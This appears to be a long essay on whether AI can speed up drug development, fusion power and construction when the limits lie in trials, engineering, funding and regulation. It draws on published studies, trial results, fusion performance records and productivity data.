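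Researchers can also get more out of weak models by combining ones that fail for different reasons. Suppose four models each have a correlation of 0.3 with results in patients, and their errors are independent. Their average score has a correlation of about 0.53. If researchers test 1,000 candidates in all four models, the top-scoring candidate has about a 24 percent chance of being among the best 1 percent, compared with 14 percent if they test 100,000 candidates in one model.

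Scannell calls this "uncorrelated wrongness", and it is why he co-founded Etheros, which develops drugs for nervous system diseases. Its compounds had shown benefits in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies in macaques, rats, mice and pigs with very different injuries. Scannell has a financial interest in the argument. Errors in animal studies are also probably never fully independent, because none of the animals is human.

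### Why companies don't build better models

Nearly everyone in drug development wants better models, but a company that pays for one often can't keep the benefit to itself. Suppose it spends $100 million on a realistic model of a cancer and discovers a protein worth targeting. Once it publishes its first results in patients, rivals know which protein to target and can design their own molecules without paying for the model. Patents protect new molecules much better than they protect this kind of insight.

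Universities do not fill the gap, because checking whether a mouse responds to known drugs as patients do is slow, dull work that rarely leads to a prestigious paper. Scannell takes the view, which he admits is cynical, that a striking result that turns out to be wrong helps a scientist's career far more than a correct but dull finding that something does not work.

Even a company that wants to pay for better decisions may be unable to calculate their value. Companies run medium-sized trials because the results help predict those of large ones, but standard financial models give each stage its own chance of success, as if the stages were independent. They include no measure of how well a company tells good drugs from bad, so a better test appears to have no value. Scientists who know that their experimental model is poor may also keep quiet, because admitting it could end their project.

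In 2018 about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials. Companies had chosen them with cell and animal models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

So good models are scarce partly because researchers lack knowledge and partly because of incentives. Scannell and Bosley recommend that researchers test many models against the known effects of approved drugs. AI could help with this soon, because much of the human data already exists, but governments or foundations would probably have to pay for the work.

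### Do better drugs make trials faster?

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that once AI designs better drugs, clinical trials will be much faster and might take one year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei has confused the success rate of drugs in trials with the length of the trials. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials turn out to be safe and effective. A trial's length depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and waiting for the drug to act. Even if everyone is sure a drug will work, patients still have to take it for as long as the trial lasts.

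Teslo is right that confidence doesn't shorten a trial, but a better drug may also have a larger effect, which is easier to detect. A trial that counts bone fractures needs about 250 fractures among its participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that prevents 30 percent of them, but only about 22 if the drug prevents 70 percent. Amodei's prediction is therefore more plausible if AI finds much stronger drugs than if it only gets better at avoiding failures. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but does not consider this a general solution. A trial that stops after 22 fractures may also be too small to reveal rare side effects.

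Higher success rates would still matter a great deal for Eroom's law, which is about cost. If one in five drugs entering trials succeeded instead of one in ten, companies would need half as many trials for each approval, even if each trial took as long as before.

### Osteoporosis

Teslo's test case is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. It has an unusually good animal model. Rats lose bone after researchers remove their ovaries, much as women do after menopause, and the rats' response to a drug predicts the response in patients. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7 percent of Phase III trials, the large final trials before approval, compared with an average of about 57.8 percent for all diseases.

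Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drug candidates in late-stage trials, despite such good odds and so many patients. Fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk, so a Phase III trial typically enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years, and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

Better prediction would only modestly reduce the cost per successful trial. If a trial costs $750 million and succeeds 83.7 percent of the time, companies spend about $896 million per success. Predicting every failure in advance would lower that to $750 million, a saving of 16 percent.

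The osteoporosis case is good evidence that a valid model and a high success rate are not enough to attract investment. It is weaker evidence that long trials alone keep companies away, because osteoporosis also has effective and very cheap generic drugs. Having to compete with them, the "better than the Beatles" problem, could explain some of the missing investment.

A comparison between cancers is stronger evidence that trial length matters. About 92 percent of FDA approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival, compared with about half for solid tumors. A 2015 study that Teslo cites found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent, partly because a shorter trial leaves more years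 before the patent expires. Blood cancers and solid tumors also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the investment gap.

### Ways to shorten the wait

For osteoporosis, the obvious surrogate endpoint is bone density. An effective drug changes it in most patients, but few of them would have had a fracture, so a trial that measures density can be far smaller than one that counts fractures. Getting the measure accepted took a 12-year effort. Teslo blames institutions more than science: each company held its own trial data, nobody had much reason to fund a measure that every competitor could use, and the approval process was slow and hard to follow.

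Regulators also had good reason to be cautious. In a trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about a third, but it did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and patients who took it had more fractures elsewhere. The new bone was apparently denser but not stronger. AI can search old trial records for better surrogates only if companies agree to share those records.

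Early trials could also start sooner. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials, and researchers then only have to notify the regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, researchers typically also have to apply to the FDA. Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving a drug to patients in about half the time US sites take, though this estimate comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

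China has also made it easier to start a trial. Since 2018, companies there have been able to begin one if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. In 2025, the regulator introduced a 30-day track for some innovative drugs. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 79 new drugs launched in 2025, 30 of them only in China.

Faster early trials don't shorten a three-year fracture trial, but they could improve the drugs that reach it. Teslo points out that AI for drug development learns mostly from data on cells and animals, and that richer human data has to come from trials. If the first small trial of a new kind of drug starts a year sooner, researchers can correct their models a year sooner. This may be the more important effect of the Australian system, because the system then increases predictive validity as well as speed.

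For now, drug development is getting slower. The IQVIA Institute found that trials took longer in 2025 and that the gap between one trial and the next grew by three months. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that total development time matched the longest of the past decade.

Scannell expects AI to change drug development the way electricity changed factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts, which helped little. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as they rebuilt factories around small motors at each workstation. He suspects that many "AI-native" drug companies are still at the first stage. We can't tell from the comparison how long the rebuilding will take this time, and he calls the course of such changes very hard to predict.

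### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

The most widely cited figures come from a 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group. *Redefining drug discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that 21 of the 24 AI-generated molecules that had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 succeeded, compared with a usual success rate of 40 to 65 percent. In Phase II, AI-designed drugs succeeded about 40 percent of the time. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* quotes the same rate from the research firm PitchBook, which counts only ten completed trials and puts the industry average at 29 percent.

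| Phase | Main question | AI-designed drugs | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is the molecule safe, and does the body handle it well? | 21 of 24 | 40–65% |
| II | Does it work against the disease? | About 4 of 10 | 29–40% |
| III | Does the benefit hold up in a larger trial? | Too few to count | About 58% |

With samples this small, the true Phase I rate could plausibly be between 68 and 97 percent, and the true Phase II rate between 12 and 74 percent. The Phase I advantage is therefore probably real for this group of drugs, but in Phase II, AI could have helped a lot, made no difference, or done harm.

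*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another 2026 review, explains that Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule, while Phase II tests whether attacking the chosen target helps patients. On this reading, AI has become good at designing molecules with good properties but has not yet made it easier to know which targets matter. Most of the improvement so far has therefore been in chemistry, which was not the main bottleneck.

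Even the Phase I advantage may partly reflect which projects AI companies choose. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI drug programs involve well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" very loosely and that they reported many of the outcomes themselves.

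Newer data from Roland partly answer the objection about easy projects. Roland compares AI-enabled programs at small companies with other programs at companies of the same kind and size. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI-enabled programs succeeded in Phase I, well above the rate for their peers. In Phase II, they succeeded about as often as their peers. If AI were only helping weak drugs get through Phase I, the AI-enabled programs should fail more often in Phase II, and they don't. However, Roland used a small set of programs with verified AI involvement, and industry-wide success rates have not changed.

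If Phase I success rose from about half to 21 in 24 and later phases stayed the same, about 1.7 times as many drugs entering trials would be approved. The saving per approved drug would be smaller, because Phase I failures are cheap compared with later ones. Boston Consulting Group also judged the net effect positive but modest, according to ProMarket.

Most of the individual failures concern biology. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's drug REC-994 had limited efficacy and that Exscientia stopped a cancer program after a competitor's data suggested the approach would not work well. But problems in chemistry remain too. IntuitionLabs notes that Schrödinger stopped work on its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

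Whether the psoriasis pill zasocitinib counts as a late-stage success for AI drug design depends on how broadly we define AI design. Nimbus and Schrödinger developed it with heavy use of computer simulation. Takeda, which bought the drug, reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two Phase III trials. It blocks an enzyme that an approved psoriasis drug already targeted, so the result is good evidence for computational chemistry but little evidence about whether AI can choose targets.

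### Rentosertib

Rentosertib tests both abilities, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its Phase IIa trial, an early test in patients, enrolled 71 people at 21 sites in China. Higher doses gave better results. Over 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 milliliters in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, while patients on a placebo lost an average of 20 milliliters. This is encouraging evidence about the target, but with so few patients in each group, the real benefit could be much smaller.

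Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase III trial. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the company plans to enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China, who will take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main outcome is how fast their forced vital capacity declines. This is a substitute for what patients care about most, and using it is one reason 320 people may be enough. The trial also records how long patients go before the disease gets measurably worse.

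Insilico took about 30 months to get from the target to Phase I, a stage that often takes three to six years. Phase I began in early 2022. If recruitment, the 52 weeks of treatment, the analysis and the regulator's review take another three to four years from September 2026, clinical development will have lasted about eight years. Even if AI had done the first 30 months of work instantly, the whole process would be less than a quarter shorter.

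Waiting for the drug to act takes only about 15 months of those eight years, with 12 weeks of treatment in the Phase IIa trial and 52 weeks in Phase III. Most of the rest goes to recruiting patients, analyzing results, raising money, planning the next trial and getting approval. Insilico announced its Phase IIa result in late 2024 and treated its first Phase III patient almost two years later. Ready funding and a regulator willing to review data as it arrived could have shortened that gap without any new science.

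## Fusion power: rising performance without a power plant

Fusion researchers can measure how close they are to their physical goal, whereas a drug company can't tell from its laboratory scores how close it is to a cure. By the usual measure, the best magnetic fusion machines improved about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995. Yet nobody has built a fusion power plant, and the 1995 record still stood thirty years later.

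### What the plasma has to do

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse to produce a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy, and a neutron, which carries the rest. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse at a useful rate only in a plasma, a gas so hot that the electrons have left their atoms.

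In 1955 John Lawson worked out how hot, dense and well insulated a plasma must be to keep itself hot through fusion. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) sets out his reasoning. Fusion produces helium nuclei that heat the plasma, while the plasma loses energy as radiation. Both effects grow with the square of the density, so below about 50 million degrees the plasma loses more than it gains at any density. Above that temperature, fusion heating must also make up for the heat that leaks out. The *energy confinement time* is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out, so a longer time means better insulation. The *Lawson criterion* gives, for each temperature, the smallest product of density and confinement time at which fusion heating makes up for all the losses.

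Researchers often combine the three quantities in one number:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time.

The temperature is in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each equal to about 12 million degrees. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds the plasma with magnets, fusion releases as much energy as the heating delivers when the triple product is roughly 10<sup>21</sup> keV·s/m³ at a temperature of 20 keV or a little more. Laser machines instead crush a fuel pellet to a very high density, and it flies apart in about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

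A high triple product doesn't guarantee much fusion, because extra density can't make up for a plasma that is too cold. Two shots at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, had the same triple product, one in June 2017 and the other in August 2021. The 2021 shot was more than twice as hot and released 27 times as much energy.

### Gain in the plasma, in the plant and in the accounts

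*Scientific gain* is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. It leaves out the electricity that the heating equipment wastes and the heat that the turbines can't convert.

Suppose a plant delivers 100 megawatts of heating to its plasma, its heating equipment is 40 percent efficient, and its turbines turn 40 percent of all the heat into electricity. The heating equipment then uses 250 megawatts of electricity. At a scientific gain of 1, the turbines produce 80 megawatts. The plant breaks even at a gain of about 5, and at a gain of 20 it has 590 megawatts left to run its pumps, cooling and magnets and to sell. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical plants will probably need a gain of at least 20 if they use magnets and at least 100 if they use lasers, which waste more electricity.

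NIF's best shot, in April 2025, had a gain of 4.13. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, even on optimistic assumptions, the fusion energy from that shot would have generated about an eightieth of the electricity the shot consumed.

A fusion plant with plenty of electricity to sell can still lose money. Dennis Whyte and colleagues at MIT have proposed measuring this with "economic Q", the ratio of the capital a plant gains over its lifetime to the capital its owners spend (MIT Climate, 2026). The ratio has to exceed 1 for the plant to make money.

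### A record from 1995

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists the results of dozens of machines. These are some of the record-setting tokamaks, along with projections for two unfinished ones.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 1974 | TFR, France | 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
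| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 6.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 2027 (projected) | SPARC, United States | About 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

The record doubled about every 15 months until 1984, then about every four years until 1995. No tokamak in the 2025 list has beaten it since.

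The flat stretch is partly an artifact of using the triple product as the measure. TFTR's record plasma was hotter than ideal, and its scientific gain was only 0.16. JET reached a gain of 0.63 in 1997 with a lower triple product. JET's last campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, aimed for long pulses instead of records. One pulse in the 2023 campaign released 69 megajoules, the most any tokamak had produced in a single pulse.

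But the main reason seems to be that nobody finished a bigger machine. Governments approved JET and TFTR in the 1970s, and ITER, the next large step, is still under construction. Physicists kept learning in the meantime. In 1982 they discovered that a plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once the heating passes a threshold, but they could not reliably predict that threshold. Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, reports that a group at the Swiss university EPFL now has a model that can.

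NIF's laser, by contrast, was already running. Between August 2017 and April 2025, its researchers raised the energy from their best shots about 160-fold, while the laser energy rose by only about a quarter. So progress can be very fast when people can try new ideas on a machine they already have.

### Always thirty years away

According to an old joke, fusion is thirty years away and always will be. This is a persistence argument, which depends on the premise that people tried to remove the constraint. That premise can be checked against a 1976 plan from ERDA, the US government's energy research agency. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* gave five possible dates for a demonstration plant, depending on how hard the country tried.

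| Program | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Might never happen |
| II. Moderate expansion, one project after another | Early 21st century |
| III. Aggressive | Late 1990s (1998 in the detailed version) |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| V. Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 |

ERDA estimated the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars, or about $75 billion today. Over 20 years, the 1978 figure averages $750 million a year.

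*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) recounts that Congress passed a law in 1980 for a 20-year, $20 billion fusion program, but the government never carried it out. In a revised plan, the US Department of Energy (DOE, 1985) explained that fusion had become less urgent as the energy crisis faded. In 1990 an expert panel set a new target of 2025, assuming that the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress instead cut the budget to $244 million in 1996 and to $225 million in 1997, which was less than $100 million in 1978 dollars. It also had the TFTR experiment shut down and took the United States out of the ITER project for several years.

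The demonstration plant was 22 years away in 1976 and 35 years away in 1990, but the country never funded the schedule behind either date. The joke is therefore weak evidence that fusion resists serious effort. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion center, goes further in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, where he predicts that fusion will happen if the country funds it seriously.

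That doesn't follow from the missed dates. Dean chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he is not a neutral judge of whether it would have worked. ERDA made the dates depend on physics and engineering results as well as funding. GAO (1979), Congress's auditor, warned that nobody knew whether fusion would become commercially viable. The planners also didn't know that the 1982 discovery would help them, or how hard some of the engineering would be.

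ITER suggests that steady funding alone doesn't keep a fusion project on schedule. Governments representing more than half of the world's population are paying for it, yet it has been delayed repeatedly. In 2024 its managers moved the first deuterium-tritium experiments from 2035 to 2039, partly because of defects in large components that had already arrived. ITER is an imperfect test of what funding can do, because its members make many parts separately for political reasons, and a single country might have built it faster.

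The constraint on fusion was expensive to test and arguably went largely untested. Someone who predicted in 1976 that fusion would come by 1998 needed to be right about plasma physics, materials and twenty years of American budgets. AI might help with the physics and materials. A cheaper design would help with the budgets, but low oil prices would still have made fusion look less urgent.

### What limits fusion now

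Most of the remaining problems lie outside the plasma. Simulation can help with all of them, but each also requires building something.

| Constraint | What simulation can shorten | What needs a built machine |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron damage | The search for promising materials | Years of exposure to fusion neutrons |
| Tritium supply | The design of systems that make it | Proof that a plant can make and recover enough |
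| Plasma control | The training of controllers | Tests on plasmas that mostly heat themselves |
| Size and cost | The search for smaller designs | Manufacture, assembly and repair |

Neutrons have no electric charge, so they pass through the magnetic field and strike the wall, where they knock atoms out of place and leave gas inside the metal. The National Academies report *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) warned that a pilot plant's materials would suffer far more of this damage than ITER's. Simulations can narrow the choice of alloys, but their predictions for ten years of damage are hard to trust until someone has exposed samples to similar neutrons.

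Tritium is scarce because it decays with a half-life of about 12 years. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms a year, and the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. Plants will have to make their own by surrounding the plasma with a "blanket" of lithium, which neutrons turn into tritium. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons miss the lithium, so the blanket also needs a material such as beryllium or lead to multiply the neutrons. The committee judged every blanket design to be at an early stage.

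Developers also can't start with a tiny plant. The National Academies committee notes that fusion has to supply most of the plasma's heat, which requires a minimum amount of fusion power. Most designs produce 100 to 500 megawatts of heat.

Machine size is the constraint that has moved most. Other things being equal, a plasma's fusion power per cubic meter rises with roughly the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, uses a newer kind of superconductor to reach a field more than twice as strong as ITER's. Its plasma should hold heat only a fifth as long as ITER's but be four times as dense, so the projected triple products are similar even though SPARC is less than a third as wide. The smaller size became possible largely because superconducting tape improved, which a forecaster who studied only plasma physics could easily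 have missed.

### How much time AI could save

AI has already helped control plasmas. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind and EPFL trained a controller in a simulator and then used it to run the 19 magnetic coils of a Swiss tokamak. It held plasmas in several shapes and also held two separate plasmas at once. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. Google DeepMind has worked with Commonwealth Fusion since 2025 to simulate the company's SPARC tokamak and find good ways to run it.

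These control problems suit AI because a pulse lasts seconds, researchers can run many in a day, and they can see whether the plasma stayed stable. But researchers tested both controllers on machines whose behavior they already knew well. A plasma that mostly heats itself may behave differently, and nobody has run one in a tokamak.

Suppose a commercial fusion plant is three machines away, and each machine takes seven years to build and three years to learn from. The total is 30 years. If AI cuts the learning to one year per machine, the total falls to 24. If better simulation also lets developers skip one of the machines, it falls to 16. Halving the construction time of the remaining two would bring it down to nine.

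Developers can also overlap the steps. Commonwealth Fusion is already designing ARC, its first power plant, even though SPARC has not run yet. *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the company has published five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's physics. Starting early saves years if SPARC works as planned but wastes money if it doesn't. ERDA noted in 1976 that a program can aim for an earlier date with the same funding if it accepts more risk. Better simulations would reduce that risk, and they may be AI's largest contribution.

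### The private machines in late 2026

Fusion funding has become less scarce. Marshall (2026), in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, reports that the industry has raised $14.2 billion since 2021. That is still less than a fifth of the 1976 plan's total, and dozens of companies with competing designs share it.

Commonwealth Fusion predicts on its blog that SPARC will be the second machine, after NIF, to pass a scientific gain of 1 (Shankland, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026). The company once expected to run SPARC in 2025, and Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027. Pacific Fusion, which crushes its fuel with electrical pulses, broke ground in August on a $1 billion test machine in New Mexico. It aims for net energy gain in 2030 (Heatmap News, *Pacific Fusion Just Broke Ground on a $1 Billion Test Reactor*, 2026). Helion promises electricity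 for the grid by 2029, though Pasternack reports that some physicists think its promises are ahead of its results.

Some announcements are about much earlier steps. General Fusion heated a plasma past 1 keV in October, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the lowest temperature at which fusion heating could exceed radiation losses. Proctor (2026), in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*, reports a company record of 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot. That many neutrons would correspond to at most about 4 joules of fusion energy, compared with 8.6 million joules for NIF's best shot.

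NIF fires about two shots a day with a large expert crew. A laser power plant would need to fire at least ten a second, more than 400,000 times as often.

About 70 percent of fusion companies expect commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks 2026, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*). They need investors to believe this forecast. The physicist Steven Cowley complains in ASME's *Fusion Time* that their private claims to investors get much less scrutiny than public research.

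### How fast costs might fall

Builders usually get better with practice. Economists describe this with a learning rate *x*, the fraction by which cost falls each time the number of units ever built doubles. If the first plant costs *C*, the *n*th costs

*C* × (1 − *x*)<sup>log₂ *n*</sup>.

*Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) derives the learning rates implied by cost estimates from 56 studies. These rates averaged 19.5 percent for magnetic machines and 30 percent for laser-type machines. Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich estimate that 2 to 8 percent is realistic. IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* quotes Tang on the "large discrepancy" with earlier assumptions.

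| Learning rate | Cost of the 10th plant, compared with the first | Cost of the 100th |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 87% |
| 8% | 76% | 57% |
| 19.5% | 49% | 24% |
| 30% | 31% | 9% |

The learning rate greatly affects how many plants the industry must build before fusion power is cheap enough for wide adoption. In the studies that Böhnlein and colleagues collected, electricity from a first magnetic fusion plant would cost about $207 per megawatt-hour. POWER Magazine reports that Bob Mumgaard, who runs Commonwealth Fusion, has put the price needed for wide adoption at around $50. If all of a plant's costs fell together, the industry would reach $50 after about 93 plants at a learning rate of 19.5 percent, but would need more than 100,000 at 8 percent.

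None of these rates comes from fusion plants, because none exist. Böhnlein and colleagues paired cost estimates for first plants with estimates for tenth plants, often from different studies and decades, so the 19.5 percent reflects how optimistic fusion plant designers are. Böhnlein and colleagues judge that rate infeasible, mainly because the rate for nuclear fission has been only 2 to 15 percent, and in some places fission's costs rose. The comparison with fission is reasonable for large plants built on site but less convincing for small machines that a factory could make in quantity, though most of those designs are also further from working.

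Learning rates also don't account for new designs. If someone halves the size of the machine, the first plant of the new design starts from a lower cost, which the old curve does little to predict. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026) gives $51 to $86 per megawatt-hour for one family of compact designs, about the same as electricity from gas. But those figures come from a 2017 study and assume a mature industry, and the review describes the cost of first plants as speculative.

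Cheaper borrowing could help too. Böhnlein and colleagues found that lowering the cost of capital from 7 percent to 5 or 3 percent cuts the cost of electricity by 19 to 38 percent. If costs fell 8 percent with each doubling of the number of plants built, it would take about 50 plants to achieve the larger saving through experience alone.

### Which milestone?

In 2015 someone could have said that the main obstacle to fusion was getting more energy out of the fuel than went into it. NIF did this in December 2022, and the obstacles to a laser power plant became the laser's efficiency, its firing rate and the cost of each pellet. If SPARC succeeds, neutron damage and tritium will matter more for magnetic fusion, and if engineers solve those problems, price will matter more.

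| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific gain above 1 with lasers | NIF reached it in 2022 |
| Scientific gain above 1 with magnets | Not yet; SPARC is the likeliest to be first |
| A plant with electricity left over to sell | Not yet |
| A plant that makes its own tritium | Not yet |
| Electricity at a competitive price | Unknown, because nobody has built a first plant |

An optimist can correctly cite the first row and a skeptic the last, so they should agree on a row and a date before either uses fusion as evidence about AI. A single result should also change the forecasts for different rows by different amounts. If SPARC reaches a gain of 10 in its first year, a forecaster should become much more confident about surplus electricity by 2040, but only a little more confident about cheap electricity by then, because SPARC has no tritium blanket and will provide little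 evidence about how long a plant's walls last.

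## Construction: known methods at rising cost

Nobody has built a fusion power plant yet, so nobody knows everything it will take. But builders have known how to make houses, subways and fission reactors for generations, and in the United States each now costs far more than it once did, even after adjusting for inflation. If technical knowledge were the only limit on construction, costs should have fallen as that knowledge grew.

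### Fifty years without progress

Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, measured value added per worker in American construction, adjusted for inflation. Value added is what builders earn minus what they spend on materials and other purchases. During the 1950s and much of the 1960s, value added per worker grew faster in construction than in the economy as a whole. In construction, it had started falling by about 1970, and in 2020 it was about 40 percent lower than in 1970. Productivity in manufacturing rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

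The measured decline in construction productivity could be an error in the statistics. In dollars, output per worker in construction kept up with the rest of the economy, so the decline comes from the price index that statisticians use to remove inflation. Construction prices rose at the same rate as other prices until 1970, but since then they have risen about 2.1 percentage points a year faster, nearly tripling relative to other prices. If buildings cost more because they are better, an index that misses the improvement understates what builders produce. Unmeasured quality improvements would have to explain about half of the extra price growth for productivity to have been flat since 1970, and nearly all of it for construction to have kept up with the economy.

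Goolsbee and Syverson looked for other explanations of the price rise and found little. Materials prices rose about as fast as prices in general, construction wages rose only slightly faster than wages elsewhere, and profit margins hardly changed. Builders didn't lack equipment either, since their stock of capital grew a little faster than the whole economy's. Three separate counts of construction workers agree closely.

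They then avoided using prices by counting houses. In the early 1990s, builders of single-family houses completed 2.63 houses per worker per year. In the five years to 2020, the figure was 2.35. Houses had become larger, so floor area per worker rose, but only by about 0.5 percent a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy. Floor area doesn't capture better wiring and insulation, so even this measure may understate productivity growth. The evidence for stagnation is strong, but the 40 percent decline depends on a price index that nobody can fully check.

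In most industries, efficient producers take business from inefficient ones, which raises average productivity even if no company improves. In construction, the states with the most productive builders did not gain a larger share of the nation's building, and some results suggest that they lost share. This may help explain the stagnation. Unlike factories, which can ship their products across the country, builders have to go to the site and often need local permission to build there.

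Goolsbee and Syverson leave the underlying cause open. Construction productivity fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries with comparable data, so a cause found only in American law can't be the whole explanation.

### Small projects and small firms

*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) extended the count of homes per worker back to 1900 and found that it was flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell. By the paper's estimate, an employee of a general contractor produced 0.96 homes in 1939 and 0.98 in 2022. Over roughly the same period, the number of cars per autoworker rose from about 5 to 25.

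Levitt & Sons, the most famous builder of the boom years, bought 1,400 acres of Long Island farmland in 1947. It split house building into 26 steps and gave each step to a team that moved from one nearly identical house to the next. By 1948 it was finishing more than 35 houses a day. Harper's and Time wrote about the company, and other builders copied its methods, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why Americans stopped building this way.

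D'Amico and colleagues blame land-use regulation. In their model, a large project is less likely than a small one to get local approval, so builders propose small ones. A manager can't supervise a hundred sites with two houses each as well as two sites with a hundred houses each, so small projects lead to small firms. Small firms have little reason to invest in new technology, because they can use it on only a few houses. The model predicts that rules restricting each project make firms smaller, which is unusual because rules that make it expensive to enter an industry tend to leave it with fewer, larger firms.

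Construction firms are very small. About 40 percent of the people who build new single-family houses work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 percent of manufacturing workers. The share of housing in large projects has fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Levitt's later development in Pennsylvania covered about 6,000 acres. In a sample of 3,600 sites that developers bought for houses between 2013 and 2018, the largest was 1,049 acres and the median was seven.

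Builders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per employee as builders with fewer than 20. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that if half of this link between size and productivity is causal, home builders would be about 60 percent more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes. That would roughly cancel a 40 percent decline, but construction would still be far behind manufacturing. Half may be too high, because large builders subcontract much of the work, and subcontractors' workers don't count as the builder's employees.

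The direct evidence on regulation points the same way but is weaker. Revenue per construction employee is about 5 percent lower in a city with San Francisco's level of regulation than in one with Atlanta's. That difference is small compared with fifty years of lost growth. But comparing cities can't detect the most important effect in the model, which is that some inventions never happen. If strict rules in many cities keep the national market for building technology small, builders in Atlanta lack those inventions too.

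### Highways that cost three times as much

Large contractors build highways for state governments, so small firm size can't explain the cost of highways. Brooks and Liscow (2023), in *Infrastructure Costs*, found that a new mile of Interstate highway cost more than three times as much in the 1980s as in the 1960s, after adjusting for inflation. In *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?* they put the cost at about $8.75 million a mile until 1969 and about $25 million by the 1980s, in 2016 dollars. The federal government paid for 90 percent of construction throughout, and planners had chosen most of the routes by the mid-1950s.

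The increase is about as large after adjusting for terrain and population, so the states do not seem to have built the hardest miles last. Wages and materials prices barely rose, which also counts against Baumol's cost disease as an explanation. So each mile must have taken more labor and materials. After 1970, the share of miles with an elevated section rose by 28 percent, routes became less direct, and states started to build noise walls, which had been almost unknown.

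Brooks and Liscow offer two explanations. The first is that richer people want better highways. Rising incomes and house prices statistically account for about half of the increase. The second is "citizen voice". From about 1970, new laws and court decisions gave residents more power to challenge projects, and new movements helped them organize. In the main analysis, growth in land-use lawsuits accounts for 38 percent of the increase, although Brooks and Liscow put it at "about a quarter" in their introduction. The two effects overlap, so together they account for about 65 percent.

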